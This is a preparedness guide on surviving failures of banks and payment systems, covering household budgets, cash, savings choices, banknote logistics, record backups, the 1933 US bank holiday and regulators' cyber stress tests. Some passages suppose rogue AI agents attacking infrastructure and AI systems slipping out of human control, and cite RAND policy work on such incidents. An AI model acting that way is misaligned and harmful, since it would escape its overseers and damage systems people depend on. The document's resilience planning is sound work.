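Stored water is worth having in case infrastructure fails after all, since a family of four needs only 36 litres for three days. The online proposal *Do you want a first-principled preparedness guide* suggests that an independent supply of clean water would protect a household better than an independent electricity supply, and that a bunker would hardly reduce the household's risk of dying.

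Medicine is the hardest item to replace, because neighbours can't share a prescription the way they can share rice. The UK checklist advises people to request repeat prescriptions up to five working days before they need them. It also advises parents to keep baby formula that doesn't need boiled water.

*Cash in your emergency kit*, from the Dutch central bank (DNB), recommends small notes and about 50 coins. If all its customers pay with €50 notes, a shop soon runs out of change, and people with only large notes then cannot buy bread. DNB advises setting a little aside over several months. In its *Majority of consumers aware of advice on cash for emergencies* (2026), a survey of more than 1,700 people, 71 percent knew the advice and 58 percent held the recommended amount. A third of the rest said they hadn't got around to it.

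Printed statements matter most if an intruder has altered a bank's records. A statement from before the intrusion is evidence of what the balance was, but it doesn't prove the current balance, because the customer may have spent the money since. Printing a new statement every month keeps the period it doesn't cover short. Each adult should also have copies of identity papers, loan agreements and insurance policies, perhaps with a second set at a relative's house. Neither set should include passwords.

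A radio is worth the $30 or so it costs because the family will need to know which banks are open and whether shops are taking vouchers. The UK checklist suggests writing down station frequencies beforehand.

A second bank account is useful up to a point. In the supplier failure, where 30 percent of accounts are offline, extra accounts improve a family's chance of paying by card in a given shop:

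Chance of paying by card with *n* accounts = (1 − 0.3ⁿ) × 0.7

A second account raises the chance from 49 to 64 percent, and a third raises it to 68 percent. More accounts cannot raise it above 70 percent, because the remaining shops have lost their own banks and can take only cash or a promise to pay. The formula also assumes that the family's banks fail independently. Two banks that use the same supplier may fail together, and customers can rarely find out who the supplier is, but they can avoid choosing two brands that belong to the same group. DNB suggests that adults who share a home and have separate accounts could hold them at different banks. The Straits Times' *Does the AI panic mean it’s time to stash cash* (2026) also favours backup accounts, but points out that people need something else if digital banking as a whole fails.

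Neighbours are the only item in the table that could become more useful the longer a failure lasts. Kendra says in *Doomsday mistakes to avoid as mass outages hit US* (Skinner, 2026) that practically every study of disasters has shown the importance of groups that form to help one another. A useful arrangement identifies specific resources and needs, such as one household's camping stove, another's car with a full tank, and a third's need for someone to collect insulin. The local grocer belongs in the plan too, since Irish shopkeepers gave credit to customers they knew, and a family that always orders online has no such shopkeeper to ask.

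### A budget for a family of four

The budget below uses the earlier figure of $50 of food per person per week. It sets aside the same amount in cash, with a minimum of $200, for transport, medicine and fresh food. The other prices are rough assumptions. The budget leaves out rent because landlords will probably have to wait for it if their tenants cannot get money from their banks.

| | Three days | Two weeks | Three months |
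|---|---|---|---|
| Water | $20 | $85 | $150 |
| Food | $90 | $400 | $2,600 |
| Medicine and first aid | $30 | $60 | $250 |
| Radio, torch, power bank, printing | $70 | $70 | $70 |
| Extra storage | 0 | 0 | $200 |
| Cash | $200 | $400 | $2,600 |
| Total | $410 | $1,015 | $5,870 |

Preparing for each extra day costs about $55 between three days and two weeks, and about $63 after that, but the family is much less likely to need the provisions for day 80 than those for day 8. Food and cash account for nearly 90 percent of the three-month total because the family needs more of both for each extra day, while one radio is enough for any length of time.

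Weight limits how much water a household can store before price does. Three months of drinking water for four people weighs over a tonne, so the last column assumes two weeks of bottled water and a filter. The filter helps only if the household has access to a stream or a rain barrel.

Two weeks is a sensible target for most families that can afford it. If they spent the $400 in cash all on food, they could eat for four of the five weeks in the supplier failure, or all five if they ate a fifth less from the first day. Of the total, $400 remains as cash and another $400 is food the family will eat anyway, so the real cost is the remaining $215. Stuhlmüller's generator, battery, solar panels and satellite terminal could easily cost more than everything in the two-week column.

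Even $410 is too much for many families. Robin Cox, a professor at Royal Roads University in Canada, told Skinner that some may manage only an emergency plan, a contact list and copies of bank and card numbers, but that these are still better than nothing.

### What to do with savings

An asset that is useful in a collapse can be a poor one to retire on, and the reverse is also true.

| | Outage | Closure | Collapse | Normal future |
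|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at home | Very useful | Useful until spent | Depends on whether sellers accept it | Loses value every year |
| Gold | No use in shops | Hard to sell at a fair price | May hold value, but hard to spend | Uncertain price, no income |
| Cryptocurrency | Few shops take it | Hard to turn into ordinary money | Needs power, networks and willing sellers | Very uncertain price |
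| Land | No use | No quick sale | Valuable if the owner can farm it and prove ownership | Often sound, but slow to sell |
| Debt | Payments may be late | Payments probably postponed | Inflation may shrink it, or income may vanish first | Must be repaid with interest |
| Ordinary pension | Unaffected | Payments to pensioners may stop | Could lose much of its value | Usually the best of these |

A small gold coin is worth weeks of groceries and a shopkeeper cannot give change for it, so gold is hard to spend despite its reputation as the asset for disasters. Someone who sold gold for food during a closure would probably get a bad price, because the buyer would know the seller needed to eat. Cryptocurrency can move without a bank, but exchanges usually need banks to pay customers in ordinary money. It also relies on cryptography, so weaknesses like those Anthropic and OpenAI found could threaten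 it too. Land did better in postwar Germany, where people who could grow food had something factory workers badly wanted. Buying land would help few city families, though, because most could not farm it.

Some people who expect AI to end or transform the world wonder whether to stop saving, or to borrow heavily and never repay. thezvi's *AI*, a guide by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, advises against both, although he thinks advanced AI would very likely be disastrous. A normal future could still happen, and people who hadn't prepared for it would be in trouble. They would still have to repay a loan due in 2033, for example. He makes an exception for mortgages. He adds that savings may be valuable in a strange future too, and that Americans can empty a retirement account early in about a week, for a 10 percent penalty plus tax.

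Suppose someone can spend $5,000 now or invest it for 20 years at 4 percent above inflation, which would grow it to about $10,950. If there is a 20 percent chance that a collapse wipes out the investment, its expected value is still about $8,760. That value falls below $5,000 only if the chance of losing everything exceeds 54 percent. Mowshowitz recalls that RAND Corporation employees who planned for nuclear war did not pay into their retirement accounts. He thinks this may have been reasonable given how close the Cold War came to disaster, but those who lived to retire still needed an income.

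The calculation overstates the value of pensions in one respect. Emptying a retirement account takes a week if banks are open, but nobody can use one to buy groceries during a five-week closure. A family without any accessible savings should build those up before putting more into a pension. Those savings would also help with much more likely problems. lcamtuf observes in an online guide to preparedness that many middle-class families with one income would struggle after even brief unemployment.

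### Common mistakes

Holding too much cash can cost more than the protection is worth. At 4 percent interest and a 1 percent yearly chance of burglary, keeping $3,000 in a drawer costs $150 a year. Even if having that money in a collapse were worth $10,000, the yearly chance of collapse would have to be 1.5 percent to break even on the earlier test. Keeping $200 there costs $10 a year. Home insurance often covers some cash, though DNB advises people to check the terms.

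Another mistake is to rely on equipment. A family with a generator but no cash may be unable to buy fuel for it. Kendra adds that people need to know how to run a generator safely and where to shut off their power, gas and water.

Buying in a rush is worse, because it harms other people. Tricia Wachtendorf, who directs the Delaware centre with Kendra, told Skinner that widespread panic is a myth, and that it is harder to get people to protect themselves at all. That may well be true of most disasters, but a bank run can happen without panic. During the 2025 blackout, cash withdrawals surged in Spain's Balearic and Canary Islands, where the power was on and digital payments worked. Some of the people withdrawing cash were probably about to travel to the mainland. Others were taking a sensible precaution, but a bank can run out of cash if thousands of people do so on the same day.

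Suppose the bank from the first example, which has $95 million in deposits and $10 million in cash and reserves, serves 5,000 households. If each household withdraws $200 on the same afternoon, the bank pays out $1 million and can carry on. If each tries to withdraw $3,000, or about three weeks' spending, the total is $15 million and the bank cannot pay it all. Spread over six months, the same withdrawals come to less than $600,000 a week, which gives the bank time to raise the money. A family still building up its cash should pause withdrawals on any day when the news is about banks.

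## What banks, central banks and governments can prepare, and how to test it

How long the authorities have to restore payments or find a substitute depends on how much food and cash families keep at home. Many families have much less than two weeks' worth, so the authorities have to make the main decisions within days, using tools that already exist.

Regulators have started asking for such tools. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors dated 28 August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), warned that advanced AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across markets, according to the FSB's summary. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey told banks and technology companies to prepare for failures at several firms at once. An IMF note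 from the same year also puts less emphasis on new kinds of attack than on scale, because so many firms share the same technology. It recommends government involvement, partly because private firms have limited incentives to protect everyone else.

The survey of 25 central banks that Tronco reported shows that much preparation remains. More than 70 percent said that losing their country's biggest payment provider for a full day would pose a critical or significant danger to financial stability. Jones (2026), in *Une étude révèle que les banques centrales s'inquiètent des attaques*, adds that only two of the 25 (8 percent) expected offline payments to be widely available in such an outage. The rest were evenly divided between expecting none and expecting limited or private ones. One of the survey's two publishers, Giesecke+Devrient, makes banknotes and payment technology, so it benefits from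 concern about outages. But the answers came from the central banks, which have little reason to exaggerate how unprepared they are.

### Stopping the system, or part of it

A bank that suspects someone has altered its records can carry on, hold back some payments or close. For the earlier bank with five million accounts and three million transactions a day, each extra day of business adds 0.6 of a working day of checking for its thousand clerks if the alterations are real. Closing for a day stops a full day of payments even if the alarm is false, so the extra checking is never a sufficient reason to close. The better reason is to prevent the permanent loss of money sent on false instructions.

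That favours holding only the suspicious payments, if the bank can identify them. FIN's *BoE and PRA feed back on cyber stress test results* describes a 2022 Bank of England test in which an attacker, helped by an insider, redirected payments by changing payee details at two firms. A bank in that position could hold every payment to a recipient whose details had changed in the past month and let the others through. If it does not know what the intruder changed, it should close.

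Official deadlines push banks to stay open. The Bank of England sets an "impact tolerance", the most disruption it considers acceptable. Its *Thematic findings 2022 cyber stress test* looked at how financial stability might be affected if firms missed that limit because their data was compromised. A bank that rushes to meet a deadline with bad data passes its errors to other banks, so its plan should name a person with the authority to miss the deadline, and a deputy. The affected bank also has to tell other banks within the first hour, so that they don't start hoarding reserves.

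If the trigger is a rogue AI system, governments will make the decision with few rules to guide them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, found no clear threshold at which losing control of a system should set off an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider making incident reporting compulsory. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for managing these incidents, observes that very little existing work covers what to do once a system is out of control.

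Without a set threshold for disconnecting data centres, the order could reach banks without notice. A government could reduce that risk by deciding now which officials may give the order and requiring them to call the settlement system's operators first. Even an hour's warning would let banks finish the payments they had started and save a final copy of their records.

Knowing who was responsible for an attack would matter a great deal to a government's wider response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if agents had spread as far as in the scenario.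 Participants concluded that the country needed a detailed plan, tougher infrastructure and faster analysis before the crisis. Officials can start the payment measures below before anyone knows who is responsible.

### Keeping a copy that nobody can alter

Every later step depends on a trusted copy of the account records. US banks set up a non-profit called Sheltered Harbor in 2015 to provide one. Each night, a member bank saves its customers' account data in a format that all members share and stores it in an encrypted vault disconnected from the bank's network.

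Such copies cost little to store. If each account takes up a kilobyte, the balances of five million accounts fit into five gigabytes. Since some intruders go unnoticed for 300 days, the bank might keep a copy of every night for a month and one from every week for the rest of a year. These 78 or so copies would take up about 390 gigabytes, which fit on an ordinary disk. With weekly copies, the last clean one may be up to seven days older than the first alteration, so the thousand clerks could have about four more working days of checking. A bank that finds this too slow can keep every nightly copy for the whole year, which takes about five times the storage.

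The bank could also calculate a short digital fingerprint of each copy and store the fingerprint with the central bank. If a copy still matches its fingerprint after an attack, nobody has changed it since the bank made it. A match doesn't show that the copy was correct when it was made, so the bank still needs its older copies.

A copy of the balances is of little use without computers to run it on. In his letter, Bailey therefore asks firms to be able to restore systems from "bare metal", according to Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. That means reinstalling everything on empty machines. Martin points to a scenario in Britain's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite the hard drives of financial infrastructure and restoring the systems takes years, much longer than the four months assumed for altered records. A bank could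 shorten the wait by keeping a very simple second system that only shows balances, adds wages and subtracts purchases. It could not handle mortgages or share trading, but customers could manage without those for a few months.

### Paying wages and buying food

While engineers rebuild the machines, people need another way to pay. Each tool in the table relies on something different, so a country that has prepared two or three is less likely to lose them all.

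| Tool | What has to work | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline card purchases | Card chips and shop terminals | People already carry the cards | Somebody bears the loss if the account is empty |
| Provisional credits | A simple ledger | Wages arrive almost as usual | Some people receive too much |
| Banknotes | Vans, and machines or counters | They work without a network | People keep them at home |
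| Vouchers with a government guarantee | Printing and identity checks | They reach people without accounts | Forgery, and empty shelves if officials issue too many |
| Rationing | Shop staff | It shares out scarce food | It doesn't help anyone pay |

Fully offline digital payments are rare. Tronco cites Federal Reserve staff who in 2024 found no evidence of such a system in everyday use. Many services sold as offline can record a purchase without a connection but need one later to settle it. That is enough for an outage of a few days, but in a five-week failure the shop would be giving the customer's bank five weeks of credit. Jones reports that where offline payments exist, they often cover only urgent purchases such as food, medicine and fuel.

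The potential losses are easy to limit. Suppose that 10 million people each spend €30 a day offline for two weeks and that 2 percent of the spending has no money behind it. The loss is €84 million, or €8.40 per person. A government could promise to cover that loss, which would give shops a reason to accept the cards. The government would need to set a limit per person rather than per card, because someone with four cards could otherwise overspend on each of them.

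*Estonia readies banks for infrastructure attacks, deputy says* (Thiffault, 2026) reports that authorities in the Baltic countries are strengthening payment systems against power and telecommunications outages. Those measures would be most useful if physical infrastructure failed. In the supplier failure, the power and telephones work but the bank's own computers don't, so a shop's terminal could be online but unable to reach the bank's systems.

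Banks can cover wages with provisional credits, which they add to accounts before confirming that the money is owed and may later take back. The simplest version repeats last month's payroll. If a firm with 200 employees pays each of them $2,000 and four have since left, the repeat overpays by $8,000, or 2 percent. The firm can recover most of that later, and meanwhile 196 people have been paid on time. New employees would need a separate payment. The law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow reports similar advice that emergency cash and larger overdrafts could help maintain public confidence during incidents that corrupt retail payments.

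A withdrawal limit lets a bank pay customers before it knows which balances are wrong. In the altered-records example, 5,000 of the five million accounts are false. If every customer can withdraw up to $300 a week, the false balances can cost the bank at most $1.5 million a week. If 50 times as many accounts were false, the bank could lose up to $75 million a week, out of $1.5 billion in withdrawals if every customer took the full amount. Greece's limit of €60 a day was meant to slow a run, but a limit also works when records are doubtful, as long as it is low enough that nearly every account contains that much.

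The bank still has to find the $1.5 billion. A central bank can lend it against the bank's loans, but only if somebody can prove that the loans exist. Banks can pledge loans to the central bank before they need the money. The central bank then has its own list of the loans, which an intruder in the commercial bank's computers can't alter.

Rationing becomes necessary if frightened shoppers buy more than usual. Take a shop with four days of stock that is receiving 80 percent of its normal deliveries. If customers buy twice as much as usual, the earlier formula gives:

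4 ÷ (2 − 0.8) = 3.3 days

If the shop limits customers to 80 percent of what they normally buy, the stock doesn't shrink. Shops can impose such limits themselves, and many did in 2020. A government needs ration books only if people start going from shop to shop to get around the limits. Ration books take longer to organize and create a black market.

### How many banknotes a country needs

Suppose that 10 million people each need €30 a day in notes for 14 days, and that nobody pays any notes back in. The country needs:

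10,000,000 × €30 × 14 = €4.2 billion

This is the worst case, in which each note pays for one purchase and then stays in a till or a drawer. If shops return a share *r* of their takings, and those notes reach other shoppers after *d* days, the need falls to:

Notes needed = €300 million × [*d* + (1 − *r*) × (14 − *d*)]

| Share of takings that returns | Days until it reaches shoppers | Notes needed |
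|---|---|---|
| None | – | €4.2 billion |
| 40% | 4 | €3.0 billion |
| 60% | 3 | €2.2 billion |
| 80% | 2 | €1.3 billion |

Fast recirculation cuts the stock of cash needed by more than two-thirds, but hoarding adds to it. If each person also keeps €100 at home, the country needs another €1 billion. In the busiest week of March 2020, euro area central banks issued about €55 per person more than they took back. With 60 percent of takings returning after three days, the first week in this example requires about €138 per person, two and a half times as much, so a central bank that sized its reserves by the experience of 2020 would run short.

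It may also be unable to deliver the notes it has. The example requires €300 million a day, which is 15 million notes if the average note is €20. Suppose the country has 80 armoured vans, each van can refill 15 cash machines a day, and each machine holds 8,000 notes:

80 × 15 × 8,000 × €20 = €192 million a day

That is about €19 per person, or under €13 if a third of the crews are absent. Doubling the stock in the vaults would not get more notes to people. Larger notes would let crews deliver more value per trip, but shops would run out of change.

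Reducing the number of notes the vans must carry would help more. If shops paid their staff in notes and gave cash back to customers, so that 40 percent of takings were paid straight back out, the vans would have to deliver only €180 million a day, which they could do. Irish factories and shops did much the same in 1970, when they swapped cheques for notes. *Cash saves the day* (2026), a Swiss National Bank working paper, argues that cash infrastructure adds resilience when card payments fail. According to Jones, the survey of central banks includes a warning that this infrastructure may no longer cope with a surge in demand, because people use it less each year. Distributing the notes that the Federal Reserve once kept at Culpeper would have presented the same difficulty.

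Cash machines also check the customer's balance before paying out, so a customer whose bank is offline may be unable to withdraw cash even from a full machine. Banks could agree beforehand that any machine may pay, say, €50 a week to the holder of any valid card, and settle among themselves later.

### Checking the balances

Before full service can resume, the bank has to find out how much of its data is wrong. A random sample gives a quick first answer. If one account in a thousand is false, the chance that a sample of *n* accounts contains at least one false balance is:

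1 − 0.999ⁿ

If one balance in a thousand is false, a random sample of 3,000 accounts has a 95 percent chance of including at least one false balance. If checking an account thoroughly takes a clerk an hour, a thousand clerks can check the sample in three hours. If they find nothing wrong, the bank can be fairly confident that fewer than one balance in a thousand is false, and can start allowing limited withdrawals the same day. Sampling can't identify which of the unchecked balances are wrong. It could also miss changes an intruder made to only a few large accounts, so the bank should check all of the largest accounts as well.

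The full check compares the bank's records with those held by others. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the shared systems which clear and settle payments are likely to be key sources of clean data, and that their operators should plan for that role. Banks should write and test the comparison software before a crisis, because nobody is likely to write accurate software during the first week of one.

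Some payments will be unfinished when the system stops. The payer's bank may have subtracted $500 that the recipient's bank never added. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, treats finishing interrupted work and reconciling the results as part of recovery. If each bank sends its unfinished payments again, some recipients will be paid twice. Every payment therefore needs a number that stays the same when a bank resends the payment, so the recipient's bank can recognize a duplicate.

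For the remaining accounts, a bank could send each customer the balance it believes is right and ask for any objections, with evidence, within 30 days. Wages, pensions and shops' accounts should come first, because other people's payments depend on them.

### Reopening in stages: the bank holiday of 1933

The best-known example of closing a whole banking system and reopening it in order comes from the United States. By early March 1933, after three years of bank failures, most states had closed their banks or limited withdrawals. President Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March and closed every bank in the country from 6 March, though Treasury rules still let banks pay out what their communities needed for food, medicine and normal wages.

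On 9 March Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which let the Federal Reserve issue more notes against a wide range of bank assets. A bank could reopen only with a licence. On the evening of Sunday the 12th, Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio. Licensed banks opened the next day in the 12 cities that had a Federal Reserve Bank, on Tuesday in about 250 other cities, and on Wednesday everywhere else.

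By then about 12,000 of the country's nearly 18,000 banks had licences. More than half of the others reopened later, but about 2,000 never did. The run did not resume. The economist William Silber calculated in 2009 that by the end of March, people had returned about two-thirds of the notes they had withdrawn during the panic.

The inspections were probably not the main reason confidence recovered. Officials could not examine thousands of banks in a week, so they relied heavily on reports they already had. They also licensed the largest bank in California, Bank of America, despite the doubts of the head of the regional Federal Reserve Bank. Silber attributes the recovery mainly to the Act, because the promise of unlimited notes amounted to a full guarantee of deposits in the banks that reopened. If he is right, a government that copied the inspections without the guarantee would omit the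 more important measure.

The inspectors also had an easier task, because they only had to decide whether a bank was solvent, using paper books that nobody suspected of being forged. After an attack on the records, a licence should certify that the bank has rebuilt its machines from clean software, restored a copy of its records from before the intrusion, and passed the check on a sample of its accounts. The bank should receive the licence only if the central bank's loan is ready.

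In 1933 banks reopened in an order based on location, because the Federal Reserve Banks held the notes. Today it makes more sense to reopen by type of payment. Settlement between banks should come first, since everything else needs it. Wages and benefits should follow, then card purchases, so that people have money when the cards start working. Small withdrawals can come next. Large transfers can empty a bank, so they should wait until the earlier stages have run for several days without new errors. Officials should say at the start that they may go back a stage. Otherwise customers will take the first pause as a sign that the plan has failed.

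### Dividing the losses

Even so, some of the provisional credits will never be repaid, some balances will stay in dispute, and some firms will have failed while they waited.

For small disputes, the cheapest rule may be to believe the customer. If the 5,000 false balances are wrong by $4,000 on average, accepting every affected customer's version costs at most $20 million, or $4 for each of the bank's five million accounts. But other people might invent claims. If 1 percent of all customers falsely claimed $1,000 each, the bank would lose another $50 million. The bank could pay claims of up to $200 on a signature and ask for a statement or a payslip above that. If the same 1 percent then claimed $200 each, the false claims would cost $10 million.

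Larger losses need a set order for who pays. The bank's shareholders should pay first, because they are paid to take risks and can demand better backups. The supplier whose failure caused the outage might owe something too, though its contracts may limit the amount to much less than the damage. The government would pay whatever it had guaranteed. It can justify using taxes for this because the guarantees kept food in the shops for everyone, including people whose banks never closed.

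Deciding the order early takes little effort and affects the first week. A shop that knows who will cover an unpaid card purchase can accept the card. If the government announces only that it will "consider" compensation, shops have to guess, and many will ask for cash.

### What the exercises have covered

Regulators have rehearsed several parts of this sequence.

| Exercise | What it assumed | What it found or advised | What it left out |
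|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2022 | Altered payee details at two firms | Prepare emergency cash, ways to reroute payments and tools for matching data | Corruption at many firms |
| Bank of England, 2024 | A suspected, a confirmed and a longer attack on settlement | Firms did not fully understand the official tolerance for disruption | Shops and households |
| European Central Bank, 2024 | An attack that gets past all defences and damages core databases | "Room for improvement" | How one bank's failure affects the next |
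| US industry and Treasury, 2007 | Up to 49 percent of staff absent | The sector would cope | A second wave |

The Bank of England's tests were voluntary, and the 2022 one took place on paper, without a pass mark. That probably made firms more honest about their weaknesses, but it also meant nobody failed. The Bank's *Thematic findings 2024 cyber stress test* also calls the later test exploratory. FIN reports that participants were good at modelling scenarios and responding to them but did not fully grasp how their own problems could lead to financial instability. For example, a bank may handle its own outage well without knowing which other banks are waiting for its money.

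The European test was larger. Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement* reports that the test covered 109 banks, 28 of which had to supply additional information. The test assumed that prevention had already failed, which is the right starting point for a recovery plan. The Paypers' *ECB cyber resilience stress test reveals banks' strengths and gaps* adds that banks had to show they could restore backed-up data and coordinate with their suppliers. The results did not affect how much capital a bank must hold. But the test assessed each bank individually, and if all 109 had needed help from the same few suppliers at once, some would have waited a long time.

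Britain's market-wide simulation comes closest to the planning case. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes an infrastructure failure so severe that the whole financial sector has to shut down and restart. The Treasury, the regulators and the industry took part. Taylor Wessing's *Bank of England announces completion of latest exercise* (2024) notes similar exercises in 2018 and 2022, so some of the people who would have to restart the system have practised it more than once. A simulation can test whether they can find one another and agree on what to do, but not whether the computers would start.

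The US securities industry runs exercises called Quantum Dawn, and in 2023 it rehearsed the loss of an important supplier. These exercises and those run by regulators mostly involve financial firms and officials. A grocer, a payroll clerk and the manager of a van company would raise different problems, and a local exercise with them would cost almost nothing.

### Four harder tests

Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) mentions that the Bank of England published a list of factors for making a scenario severe enough to challenge a firm's assumptions. Four additions to a scenario would challenge the assumptions behind almost any plan for a payments failure.

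An exercise can simulate several institutions being out of action at once. Beforehand, the organisers collect the institutions' plans and add up the resources they all expect to use. If ten banks each count on 20 of the country's 80 armoured vans, they need 200 vans in total, even though each bank's plan looks fine by itself. The same check applies to spare computers, security consultants and generators. The plans pass if the banks have agreed who gets the shared resources first.

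A bank can test whether its staff would notice a corrupted backup. The organizers secretly alter a few hundred balances in a test copy, on machines with no connection to the real ones, then ask staff to restore it and time how long it takes somebody to notice. Staff who compare the restored copy with outside records before using it should find the errors within hours. If they trust the copy because it is the backup, customers would be the ones to find the errors in a real recovery. The exercise should then require the bank to go back to an older copy and estimate the extra work.

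One test is to send a third of the staff home, chosen by lot and including managers. Checking the altered records, which took a thousand clerks 37.5 working days, would take the remaining 667 about 56. Absences can also lock a bank out of its own backup. Suppose that opening the vault where the backup is kept takes two of three authorized people, and each has a one in three chance of being absent. The chance that fewer than two are available is 7 in 27, or 26 percent. With five authorized people it is under 5 percent. More key holders slightly increase the risk of theft, but that is better than being unable to reach the backup a quarter of the time.

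The organizers should give no date for recovery, answer every question about timing with "we don't know", and note which decisions stall. A good plan ties each decision to a stock that is running down. In the town example, that means guaranteeing deliveries by day 3 and wages before day 14, whatever recovery time the engineers expect. Participants should also have to write the public announcement. They can keep a promise such as "We will tell you more on Thursday", and a shopkeeper can plan around it.

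Any plan that exists today would probably fail a test of all four together, so it makes sense to begin with one and add the others in later years. The first exercise should last at least three days, because a 24-hour exercise ends before shops would run out of food, and its participants can still pay by card when they go home.
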